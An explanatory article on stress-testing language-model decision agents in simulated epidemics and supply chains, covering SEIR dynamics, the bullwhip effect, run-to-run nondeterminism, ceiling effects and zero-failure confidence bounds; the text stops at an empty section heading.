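# Stress testing language-model decision agents in simulated epidemics and supply shocks

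## Language-model decision agents, crisis simulators and stress tests

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have begun to use such models to make decisions in simulated crises. For example, a model reads the week's infection figures and sets the level of business closures in a city, or it reads the stock in a warehouse and decides how much to order. A language model used this way is called a decision agent because it repeatedly reads the state of a simulation and chooses an action that changes it. The simulators come mostly from epidemiology and operations management and are decades older than the language models.

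Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) point out in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* that nobody can yet test a policymaking agent on a real city, so researchers use simulators. The evidence about these agents therefore shows only how they perform in a particular simulator at particular settings.

### The agent loop

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from one run to the next, describes an agent's loop as S → Y → A → O → S′. The state S holds the goal, the conversation so far, stored memories, the available tools and the condition of the environment. Ordinary software turns part of that state into a prompt, and the model generates a text Y. A parser extracts an action A from the text, and the environment carries it out and returns an observation O. The software then writes all of this into the new state S′.

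In Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's version, the model (GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model) plays the mayor of a city of one million. Every seven simulated days, the prompt gives it recent case numbers, the current restriction and five remembered episodes from earlier weeks. The model returns a forecast of cases if the city opened fully, a restriction level between 0 and 1, a forecast of cases under that level and a short justification. The simulator applies the restriction, advances seven days and reports the new cases. The model makes nearly fifty such decisions in a simulated year.

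Each decision in a simulation changes the situation the agent faces next, unlike in an exam, where a wrong answer to one question leaves the next unchanged. An agent that orders far too much in week 3 has to deal with the glut in week 5, and it may repair the damage or make it worse. The natural unit of measurement is therefore the run, which is one simulation from start to finish. Each run uses one configuration, which is a complete set of simulator parameters, model, prompt, tools and constraints.

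### Epidemic simulators: SIR, SEIR and R0

The simplest epidemic model in common use divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R), hence SIR. People move between the groups at these rates:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. D is the infectious period in days. Multiplying them gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = βD, the number of people whom one case infects in a wholly susceptible population. Infections grow as long as R0 × S/N is above 1. As people recover and become immune, S shrinks, and at some point the epidemic turns down by itself. (This is a trap for anyone scoring an agent: cases that fall late in a run may owe nothing to its decisions.)

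The SEIR model adds a group E, for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on. They stay there for a latent period of L days on average:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − E/L

dI/dt = E/L − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

The latent period leaves R0 unchanged but slows the epidemic. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan set β to 0.2 per day, L to 4 days and D to 10 days, which makes R0 equal to 2. In the simpler of their two environments, a restriction level G multiplies transmission by 1 − 0.8G, apart from daily random noise.

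The restrictions needed to control the outbreak depend heavily on R0. With those values, where R0 is 2, the mayor needs G above 0.625 to make infections shrink early in the outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible. If R0 were 4, the mayor would need about 0.94. At R0 = 5, a complete closure only just holds infections level, and beyond that no policy available to the agent can stop the early growth. A higher R0 also makes infections grow faster. With no restrictions, they multiply by roughly 1.5 between weekly decisions when R0 is 2, and by nearly 2.9 when β is doubled to bring R0 to 4. Habitually waiting another week to be sure is therefore much more harmful at the higher R0.

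### Supply chain simulators and the bullwhip effect

A supply chain simulator tracks each firm's stock, orders in transit, backlog and service level. Stock is what the firm has on hand. Orders in transit are goods it has ordered but not yet received, and the lead time is the delay between ordering and receiving them. Backlog is demand the firm has accepted but not yet filled. Service level is the share of demand the firm meets on time. Each period, the simulator adds arrivals to stock, ships what it can, moves any shortfall into the backlog and charges the firm for leftover stock and unfilled orders.

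The standard teaching example is the Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for language models. The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a single supply chain. Each week, every player decides only how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players cannot talk, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. Many human players forget about the beer already on its way and order it again.

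The game tends to produce the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow from the retailer up to the factory. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a well-known example. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and shop sales of Pampers varied only modestly, but Procter & Gamble's executives found that distributors' orders varied much more and that the company's own orders for materials varied more still. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how orders can have a larger variance than sales, with the distortion tending to increase upstream.

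Even sensible players can produce this. Suppose every firm expects next week's demand to match this week's and aims to hold three weeks of demand in stock and in transit combined. Customers have been buying 100 cases a week and now buy 110. The retailer orders 140, which is 110 to replace what it sold and 30 to raise its holdings from 300 to the new target of 330. The wholesaler, whose demand has risen from 100 to 140, follows the same rule and orders 260, and the distributor then orders 740. A week later the retailer's order drops back to 110, and the wholesaler, now overstocked, orders 20. If lead times lengthen and the firms aim for five weeks of demand, the wholesaler's first order is 460 instead of 260.

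Researchers have long disagreed about whether to blame the players for swings in orders. Experiments by the system dynamics researcher John Sterman traced the swings to human misjudgement of stock and demand. *Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016), the full text of the Sloan article hosted on a Temple University site, argues that rational players in an ordinary supply chain will also produce the effect through forecast updating, order batching, price changes and the gaming of shortages. A large order swing in a language-model test is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning until somebody has run a sensible ordering rule through the same demand for comparison.

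### What a stress test is

Engineers, cardiologists and bank regulators all use the term "stress test". For supply chains, the most useful survey is Ivanov's *Literature review on the stress tests* (2025), which covers 61 papers and was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Ivanov defines a stress test as an analysis of whether a supply chain can withstand disruptions and recover from them in different crisis scenarios, so a test needs more than one scenario. The analysis can use computer simulation or people acting out a crisis. He also cites a definition from environmental engineering that goes further, in which the aim is to find the set of extreme conditions under which a system breaks or fails.

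Seventeen of the 61 papers use these tests to study the ripple effect, in which one firm's failure spreads to others, and twelve use them to measure how far a disruption lowers performance. Nine are about the COVID-19 pandemic and eight are about predicting disruptions. The other fifteen cover trust and collaboration, the link between supplier performance and resilience, comparisons of protective strategies, long-run viability, and ways to find suppliers that a firm did not know it depended on.

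Ivanov sorts the shocks by what the tester knows about their cause. Some are known interruptions to the flow of goods, such as a supplier or plant failure, absent workers or a jump in demand. Others are known but come from outside that flow, such as a blackout or a shortage of cash. In some tests the cause is unknown and the task is to find it. Long crises, such as a pandemic or the semiconductor shortage, form a separate group because firms have to recover while the disruption continues. Supplier failures appear in 32 of the papers, demand shocks in eight and logistics failures in four.

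Simulators represent most of these shocks as numbers that the tester can raise. Severity is the strength of the shock, such as how fast a disease spreads or how far demand rises. The disruption rate is the probability that a supplier, carrier or plant fails in a given period. A severity sweep is a series of tests that raises severity step by step and holds everything else fixed. The breaking point is the stress level at which an agent first falls below a stated standard, such as a 95% service level.

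Two measures in Ivanov's review show how easily a test can miss that point. Time-to-recover is how long a lost source of supply takes to return or be replaced, and time-to-survive is how long the chain can keep running without it. If a warehouse holds four weeks of stock and the simulated plant closes for three, almost any ordering rule will avoid a shortage, so the result mostly measures the opening stock. The same may be true of a simulated pandemic supply chain that ends with no shortages. The choice of indicator can also hide trouble. The fill rate at a warehouse drops as soon as goods are missing there, but on-time delivery to customers drops later because goods already in the pipeline keep arriving, and a short simulation can end before that happens.

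Most of this literature tests the whole supply chain, whereas a test of a decision agent evaluates one component within it. The agent's results therefore need to be compared with those of a reference policy, usually a simple rule or an optimiser run on the same events. Without that comparison, a tester who raises R0 to 6 in the mayor's simulated city will blame the agent for a failure that no mayor could have avoided.

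### Three properties that share the name robustness

Papers may call an agent robust because it does well across many conditions, because it gives similar results when the same test is repeated, or because its worst results are tolerable. An agent can have any one of these properties without the others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately, as robustness, consistency and safety. It adds a fourth dimension, predictability, which concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

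To measure performance across conditions, they divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones and cap the ratio at 1. Their alterations include tool failures, reordered data fields and reworded instructions. None of these changes what the agent ought to achieve, so a perfect agent would lose no accuracy. But a more contagious disease changes the right action and leads to more infections even under the best policy, so the same ratio would penalize an agent that made no mistakes. In a crisis test, the gap between the agent's results and the reference policy's at each level of severity is the better measure.

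Their formula for consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeats in which the agent succeeds at a task. It gives 0 when p is one half and 0.64 when p is 0.9. It also correctly gives 1 when p is zero, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a small spread across repeats is not evidence of quality.

Rabanser and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They deliberately leave this score out of their overall average because an average can hide a catastrophe that happens one time in a hundred. Suppose that in a supply simulation, one agent's costs are 100 in each of thirty runs, while another's are 60 in twenty-nine runs and 1,000 in the last. The second agent has the lower mean, about 91, but a hospital probably wouldn't want it ordering medicines. The run at 1,000 is a tail outcome, a rare and very bad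 result, and a study with only five runs would probably have missed it.

### Why fixing the environment seed does not fix the agent

Simulators use random numbers for demand, breakdowns and infections. A computer generates them from a starting number called the environment seed, so a tester who reuses the seed gets the same random events again. This is the right way to compare two agents on the same events, but it does not control the random numbers inside the language model.

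At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service agent facing the same situation each time has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of refusing. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and halving it in this example raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%. In an inventory game, changing one digit in an order quantity is enough to change the agent's stock three weeks later and every prompt after that.

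Commercial services return varying answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The main cause is that a server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size keeps changing. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. When two tokens are nearly tied, this slight difference determines which one is chosen. Researchers who host a model themselves can remove this source of variation with special software, but those who rent one generally cannot. OpenAI lets users set a seed, but even then it promises only "(mostly) consistent output", according to the *Guidelines for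 Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025).

A careful test needs two kinds of repetition. The first changes the environment seed to show how the agent handles different random events in the simulation. The second, an agent repeat, keeps the configuration and environment seed fixed so that only the model's own randomness differs. Long and colleagues use this distinction to separate swings in orders caused by customer demand from those the models add.

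A seed reproduces the same events only if the simulator draws its random numbers in the same sequence. If the simulator draws one number per shipment to decide whether the truck breaks down, an agent that places one extra order shifts every later draw, and two runs with the same seed no longer have the same breakdowns. Generating all shocks before the run begins prevents this.

### One configuration is one point on a surface

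An agent's result depends on severity, disruption rate, lead time and demand, and also on the model, the prompt and two kinds of chance. A study that tests one configuration estimates the average result only at those settings, and if it runs that configuration once, the error in the estimate is unknown. A user would also want to know whether the average stays level at other settings, changes gradually, or drops sharply just past the tested one.

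Cost is a large part of why so few studies test stressors in combination. Four stressors at five levels each make 625 configurations. Running each configuration with ten environment seeds and three agent repeats per seed takes 18,750 runs, and at fifty decisions per run, that is more than 900,000 model calls.

Testing an agent at a single value of R0 can hide how close it is to failing. In the mayor's city, for example, an agent that has learned nothing about epidemics might set a restriction of about 0.7 whenever cases rise. At R0 = 2, each early case then infects 0.88 others and the outbreak dies out, but at R0 = 4 each infects 1.76 others and the outbreak grows. The agent's breaking point is near R0 = 2.3, just above the value at which it looked competent, and a thousand more runs at R0 = 2 would not reveal it.

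## A simulated pandemic supply chain that reported no shortages

In July 2025, ALMutairi and Kim described a simulated medical supply chain in which language models decide how much medicine to produce, order and ship during an epidemic. In all three configurations they reported, the hospitals received everything they needed, which is the highest possible score. The result is still weak evidence of robustness, mostly because of how they set up the test.

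### How the supply chain works

In the simulation, manufacturers supply regional distributors, which supply hospitals. The reported runs have three drugs and three regions, and each step is one day. Each region has its own SIR epidemic, and its demand for medicine is the number of people currently infected plus random noise. Unlike the mayor in Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's city, the agents cannot affect the epidemic, so demand rises to a peak and falls again whatever they decide.

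Each day, the simulator also randomly decides whether each agent has a disruption, which causes a delay or an operating failure. The probability was 10% in the reported runs, so each agent would average about three disrupted days a month. Because each day was drawn separately, a long outage was very unlikely.

A hospital agent bases its order on what it can observe locally, a forecast of drug demand and an estimate of the disruption risk. It then adjusts the request by a criticality score, which reflects the danger to patients of going without the drug. The manufacturer divides its stock among the regions with a formula:

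x_r = Q × exp(αS_r) / Σ exp(αS_k)

Here x_r is the amount allocated to region r, Q is the available stock, S_r is the region's severity score, and the sum runs over all regions k. The parameter α determines how strongly the formula favours the worst-hit region. If the three scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the manufacturer has 1,000 units, the regions get about 437, 324 and 240 units with α = 1. With α = 5, they get about 786, 175 and 39. A minimum allocation stops the last region from getting almost nothing. With a floor of 10% of stock, it would receive 100 units instead of 39.

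The formula matters only when medicine is scarce. If Q is large enough, even the smallest share covers a region's demand, so a manufacturer could choose a poor value of α without causing a shortage. The system is mainly meant to allocate scarce medicines, but in a run with no unmet demand, how it divided the supply made no difference to any hospital.

### How much the language model decides

Before an agent answers, its model can call software tools that forecast the epidemic, predict disruptions, assess how critical each drug is, calculate an optimal order quantity, rank the regions for allocation and, for the manufacturer, set a production target. A model that only copied the tools' recommendations would still follow a sensible policy.

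Ordinary code then corrects the model's answer. It enforces hard limits, so an agent cannot ship more than it has or order a negative amount. Other fixed rules smooth the decisions and keep them in line with safety stock, the reserve a firm holds against surprises. If the model underestimates a rising epidemic and orders too little, one of these rules can raise the order before the hospital runs short.

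ALMutairi and Kim also connect the simulation to a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, records the regional case counts and how critical each drug is. When the manufacturer's agent submits an allocation, the simulator calls the contract's fair-allocation function, so part of the allocation that a reader might credit to the model comes from the contract.

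The simulated agents pass messages along the chain once per round and do not bargain, although ALMutairi and Kim describe the system as a negotiation among agents. So the results can't show how well language models negotiate over medicine in a crisis.

### Three perfect scores

ALMutairi and Kim used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4o. They fixed severity at 0.8 (a setting in their scenario generator, not R0), the disruption rate at 10% and the warehouse delay at one day.

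| Model | Simulated days | Service level | Unfulfilled demand | Blockchain gas used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 | 100% | 0% | 4,654,884 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90 | 100% | 0% | 12,196,526 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 100% | 0% | 5,561,802 |

Service level and unfulfilled demand are nearly the same measurement, since one is high when the other is low. ALMutairi and Kim also define resilience as the number of days a hospital takes to rebuild its safety buffer after a stockout, but these runs had no stockouts, so it could not be measured.

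Testers call this a ceiling effect. If an exam is so easy that everybody gets full marks, it can't be used to find out who knows more. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated. Their index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. ALMutairi and Kim tested only two models, but the gap between the models' scores is zero, which puts the index at 1, its maximum.

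A ceiling can also hide differences that a harder test would reveal. *SimGuide* (2026) compares ways of giving a planning agent information about its user's preferences. Its benchmark could resolve all five planned comparisons between methods with Llama 3.3 70B, but only three with GPT-4o and two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, because so many tasks already had perfect scores. *SimGuide* recommends reporting how many results sit at the ceiling alongside the average. For the medical supply chain, all three results sit at the ceiling.

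GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o may have behaved differently, judging by the blockchain records. The GPT-4o run used 19% more gas, the unit of work on a blockchain, than the GPT-3.5-turbo run of the same length. At the 30,000 units per transaction that ALMutairi and Kim report, the difference is about thirty transactions, or one extra per day. It may only reflect random events that differed between the two runs. Either way, the service level could not show whether either model behaved better.

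Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that the models have solved the task. Both models may be able to run this supply chain at a 10% disruption rate with a one-day delay. But that would apply only to one mild setting, and it wouldn't show whether a language model was needed there.

### The harder settings

ALMutairi and Kim also write that they ran sixty-day simulations with disruption rates of 5%, 15% and 25%, inventories of 1,000, 500 and 250 units, and different patterns of severity. These runs would be much more informative than the three in the table. One might expect failures at 25% disruption and 250 units, and the point at which they began would be an estimate of the breaking point.

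No results table covers those settings. The reported runs lasted 30 or 90 days and used a disruption rate of 10%, which is not one of the three values in the list. ALMutairi and Kim describe the sixty-day simulations only qualitatively, saying that allocations followed severity, the minimum supply held and the system recovered from stockouts.

A system can only recover from a stockout if one occurred, so some of the harder settings may have produced shortages, and the headline figure of 100% may describe only the easier runs. The passage may instead describe a plan for an unfinished evaluation. The paper later lists higher disruption probabilities as future work, which would be odd if full results at 15% and 25% already existed. A reader can't tell which explanation is right. The simulator accepts severity and disruption settings as command-line options, so it was at least built to test a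 range of them.

### No run without a language model

ALMutairi and Kim do not report a comparison run in which code replaces the language model and accepts whatever quantity the tools recommend, with the rest of the system unchanged. If that version also reached 100%, the test would have measured nothing about the models, whereas a result of only 80% would mean the models added the other 20 points. Researchers have made a similar comparison for an epidemic policy agent, testing it against a rule that uses no language model.

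Such a comparison can change what a result means. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, which asks an agent to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and total rows, and submit the clean set. Two leading language models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The software around the models, known as the scaffold, retried failed downloads, fetched every page, deleted duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had very little to decide.

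That benchmark's second fault was that its scorer checked the format of a submission and the agent's own account of it, but not the values. It gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987. Zhang and colleagues then made the models responsible for the decisions and compared their submissions with the true records. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if an agent submits most of the right records and few wrong ones. The F1 scores of eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0.974 to 0.000.

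The medical supply chain does not have the scoring fault. Its service level measures whether medicine reached the hospitals, and an agent can't improve it by writing a tidy report. But a sound scorer is not enough if the scaffold does the work. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models inside the original scaffold and graded them with both scorers. All seven tied under each scorer, because the scaffold submitted identical data whichever model was running. Two models that tie at 100% service, with ordering tools before them and safety-stock rules after them, are what one would expect to see if the same thing were happening in the supply chain. (It is also what one would see if both models were excellent.)

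Zhang and colleagues propose that a benchmark measures a model's capability only if the software leaves the model to make the decisions the benchmark is meant to test. Otherwise, testers can either return those decisions to the model or attribute the score to the whole system. ALMutairi and Kim suggest that their language-model agents produced "stable and adaptive decisions under pressure", but their data can't support that, because nobody knows what the system's rules would have done alone. They could reasonably claim that the whole system, with its tools, rules, contract and models, avoided shortages in three runs.

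A useless agent is still worth running as a comparison, because it can show whether a test is too easy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that counted doing nothing as a success, although an agent that returns nothing cannot look up information or interpret ticket rules. A similar agent in the supply chain would order the same amount every day or order nothing. If the opening stock and the correction rules prevented shortages for thirty days even with that agent, the simulation would be too easy to test any model.

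### What three runs without a failure can show

If a configuration has a fixed probability p of leaving some demand unmet in any one run, the probability that it meets all demand in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. A configuration that fails in one run out of five on average would get through three runs without a failure about half the time, since 0.8³ is about 0.51.

To find the largest failure rate that the data leave plausible, one asks which p would make n clean runs only 5% likely:

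(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect the doctors are looking for. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

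| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. Getting the bound below 5% takes at least 59 clean runs. A tester can also choose a maximum acceptable failure rate first and then calculate how many clean runs are needed. Carter and Woolson do this with cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients in a row take an additional protective treatment and keep their hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough because the 31% threshold is so high. A hospital network that wanted to show at the 95% level that its shortage rate was below 1% would need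 299 clean runs.

Doctors often use a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it only above 30 patients. The shortcut gives 5.1% for 59 runs, close to the exact answer, but an uninformative 100% for three runs.

The most familiar error bar in language-model testing errs in the opposite direction, by understating uncertainty. It uses the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. When every run succeeds, p̂ is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, however few runs there were. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this method on simulated evaluations with as few as three questions and found that it usually understates the uncertainty badly. They recommend the Wilson interval,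 an older formula that works well with small samples, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the success rate. If we start by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, three clean runs give an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate, which is a little lower than 63% but no more reassuring.

The safe approach is to count each whole run as one observation, which gives three in total. Across 150 simulated days, three drugs and three regions, there were 1,350 chances for a shortage, and none occurred. Putting n = 1,350 into the formula gives a bound of 0.2%, but the formula requires independent trials, and the days within a run aren't independent. A warehouse that is full on Monday will almost certainly not be empty on Tuesday, and all nine combinations of drug and region depend on the same models, rules and opening stocks. Bowyer and colleagues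 discuss a similar case, in which a test has several questions about each passage of text. Methods that ignore the grouping give intervals that are too narrow, and with little data even the usual correction doesn't fix them.

ALMutairi and Kim report one result for each configuration and no measure of spread, and the configurations differ in model or simulation length. If their failure rates also differ, the 63% bound applies to the average rate. Any single configuration, such as GPT-4o over thirty days, has only one run, so its bound is 95%. None of these bounds covers untested settings, such as a 25% disruption rate.

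One could reasonably object that 63% sounds absurdly pessimistic for a well-stocked supply chain with sensible ordering rules. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that an analyst should use what is already known instead of pretending to know nothing. They also point out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give different results. After three clean runs, for instance, one common choice gives an expected failure rate of 20% and another gives 12.5%. Deliberately cautious figures can also lead to bad decisions later. For example, a hospital that planned for shortages in 63% of epidemics would waste a great deal of money on stock.

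The 63% bound is the highest failure rate that the three runs alone leave plausible, not an estimate of how often the system fails. Showing that the true rate is much lower would require other evidence, and the best source would be many runs of the same simulator with a simple ordering rule in place of the language models. Those runs would cost almost nothing because they involve no model calls.

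### What ALMutairi and Kim set out to do

ALMutairi and Kim present their system as a prototype, and much of their paper is about connecting the agents to the blockchain. The three runs show that the parts work together. The models returned usable decisions for up to ninety simulated days, and the contract recorded them. ALMutairi and Kim say their controlled setting leaves out cascading failures, political constraints and agents that act in bad faith, and they list higher disruption probabilities, longer delays and volatile demand as the next conditions to test.

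Longer delays may be the most revealing of these. Suppose demand grows by 10% a day and an agent orders only the current day's demand. With a one-day delay, the delivery covers 91% of the hospital's needs on arrival, and a small reserve makes up the rest. With a fourteen-day delay, demand has nearly quadrupled by the time the medicine arrives, so the same order covers only 26% of it. The agent would have to forecast the epidemic correctly two weeks ahead, or hold a much larger reserve, to keep the perfect score it could get with almost no planning at a one-day delay.

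## Thirty runs of the same supply chain game

ALMutairi and Kim ran each configuration of their medical supply chain once, so nobody can tell how much of a result was due to chance. Long and colleagues measured the effect of chance directly by having language models play all four roles in the Beer Game for 25 weeks and repeating the game 30 times with the same customer demand, prompt and model. Any difference between those runs comes from the models' randomness.

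Every firm pays 0.50 a week for each case in stock and 1.00 for each case it owes. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods arrive two weeks after the supplier ships them. Customers first buy four cases a week, then eight, as in the classroom version. Each week the prompt gives an agent its stock, its backlog, the order it has just received, its own last order and its last delivery, and the agent answers with the number of cases to order. A run contains 100 of these decisions, and the result is the total cost of all four firms.

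| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is around one half for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, and the worst game cost more than twice the average.

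### What thirty runs can rank

GPT-5 mini looks slightly better than Llama 4 Maverick, with a mean cost 99 lower. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(1,772²/30 + 2,103²/30) ≈ 502

where s is each model's standard deviation and n its number of runs. The gap is only a fifth of its standard error. A 95% interval for the true difference runs from roughly 900 in Llama's favour to 1,100 in GPT-5 mini's, so thirty runs can't rank these two models. In a separate set of 20-week games the order was reversed, with Llama averaging 2,080 and GPT-5 mini 2,142, and that gap is just as uninformative.

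If the true difference were 99, each model would need about 3,000 runs for a gap of that size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. A study that ran each model once would have been almost equally likely to find either one ahead of the other. Qwen, by contrast, beat GPT-5 mini by 2,342, about seven standard errors, and its worst game cost less than either rival's average one.

The coefficient of variation can mislead when two models have very different average costs. In the 20-week games, the older GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini had almost the same standard deviation, 891 and 906. GPT-4o mini looks much steadier by coefficient of variation, at 13% against 42%, mainly because its mean cost, 7,093, is more than three times as high.

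The highest cost in the table also needs careful interpretation, because it is the highest from only thirty games. A thirty-first game would have about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

Costs also depend on the length of the game, and a tester who stopped at week 20 would have reported a much lower average cost for GPT-5 mini. Its average was 83% higher over 25 weeks than over 20, although the game was only 25% longer. Some of that increase is to be expected when backlogs build up late in the game. Average cost more than doubled for the student teams whose costs Long and colleagues list at both lengths.

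### Agent bullwhip

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues wrote in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for Harvard Business Review, that the newest reasoning models "overcame the bullwhip effect". They are more cautious in their 2026 paper, because the average costs did not show how much orders differed between identical games. They call the growth of these differences agent bullwhip.

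Let q(k,t,r) be the order that firm k places in week t of run r, with firm 1 the retailer and firm 4 the factory. The run-to-run variance of that order is

σ²(k,t) = Var_r[q(k,t,r)]

where Var_r means the variance across runs. Agent bullwhip along the chain occurs when this variance grows from one firm to its supplier in the same week:

Ψ(k,t) = σ²(k,t) / σ²(k−1,t) > 1

Agent bullwhip over time occurs when it grows from one week to the next at the same firm:

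Φ(k,t) = σ²(k,t+1) / σ²(k,t) > 1

The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing variances across weeks within a single run. If a factory ordered 4, 40, 0 and 30 cases in the same four weeks of every run, its orders would swing widely from week to week, but there would be no agent bullwhip because the orders wouldn't vary between runs.

Long and colleagues found that differences between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time, even with Qwen-3 4B, the steadiest of the three models. In week 15, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The distributor's orders also spread further apart as the weeks went by. One different order changes the later prompts of both the agent and its supplier. The agents saw the consequences of their orders every week, but this feedback did not make the runs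 converge.

### Splitting the variance

In a real supply chain, customer demand is random as well, so an order can vary because demand varied or because the agent decided differently. The law of total variance separates the two. Write D for the demand path, meaning the whole sequence of customer purchases, and m(D) for the average order that the agent places in a given week when it faces that path. Any order's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

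q − E[q] = (q − m(D)) + (m(D) − E[q])

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance on the left. On the right, the product of the two parts averages to zero, since on any fixed demand path the deviations q − m(D) cancel out. What remains is

Var(q) = Var_D(m(D)) + E_D[Var(q | D)]

The term Var_D(m(D)) is the demand part. The decision part, E_D[Var(q | D)], is the variance that remains when demand is fixed, averaged over demand paths. Suppose an agent faces a calm path twice and orders 10 and 14, then faces a busy path twice and orders 20 and 28. The path averages are 12 and 24, so the demand part is 36. The variances within the paths are 4 and 16, so the decision part is their average, 10. The total is 46, which equals the variance of all four orders.

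Sharing information or smoothing forecasts mostly reduces the demand part, so a firm that tried those remedies on an erratic agent could be disappointed. It needs to know which part is larger. Thirty runs on one demand path measure Var(q | D) for that path only. They can't show the demand part, or how the decision part changes when customers behave differently. (To estimate both, a tester has to divide the runs between environment seeds and agent repeats.)

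### How a small error grows

To explain the growth, Long and colleagues replace the language model with a textbook ordering rule and add random errors to it. Each firm tracks its inventory position, which is its stock plus goods on order minus its backlog. It forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order it received and 1 − λ to its previous forecast. Its target is θ times the forecast plus a random error, and it orders enough to bring its inventory position up to the target. A common choice for θ is the lead time plus one.

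Suppose the retailer's target is five cases too high for one week. The retailer orders five extra cases, which count towards its inventory position at once, so when the target returns to normal it orders five too few. A single error has produced two swings. The wholesaler takes both for changes in demand and adjusts its own forecast and target. The decision part of the variance at firm k is therefore at least

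2 × (σ₁²Γ^(k−1) + σ₂²Γ^(k−2) + … + σ_k²)

with

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here σ_j² is the variance of firm j's own errors, and Γ is the growth factor for each step up the chain. With a two-week lead time, θ is 3, and if λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every firm's errors have a variance of 1, the formula gives 2 for the retailer and about 56 for the factory. A five-week lead time raises Γ to 5 and the factory's figure to 312. Agents that behave like the rule should therefore be much less consistent when deliveries are slower.

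The derivation lets firms place negative orders, which means sending beer back. It also treats errors as independent between firms and weeks, although four copies of one model reading similar prompts probably make related mistakes. In this simplified system, the retailer's variance stops rising after the second week and the others' approach a ceiling, so noise around a sensible rule would be a poor explanation for an agent's orders that kept diverging throughout a long game.

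Long and colleagues ran an experiment in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Once the pipeline is full, each firm can keep its stock level steady by ordering four cases a week. The instability persisted even though demand never changed, which is evidence against the idea that the agents were merely struggling to interpret a jump in demand.

### Why voting did not help

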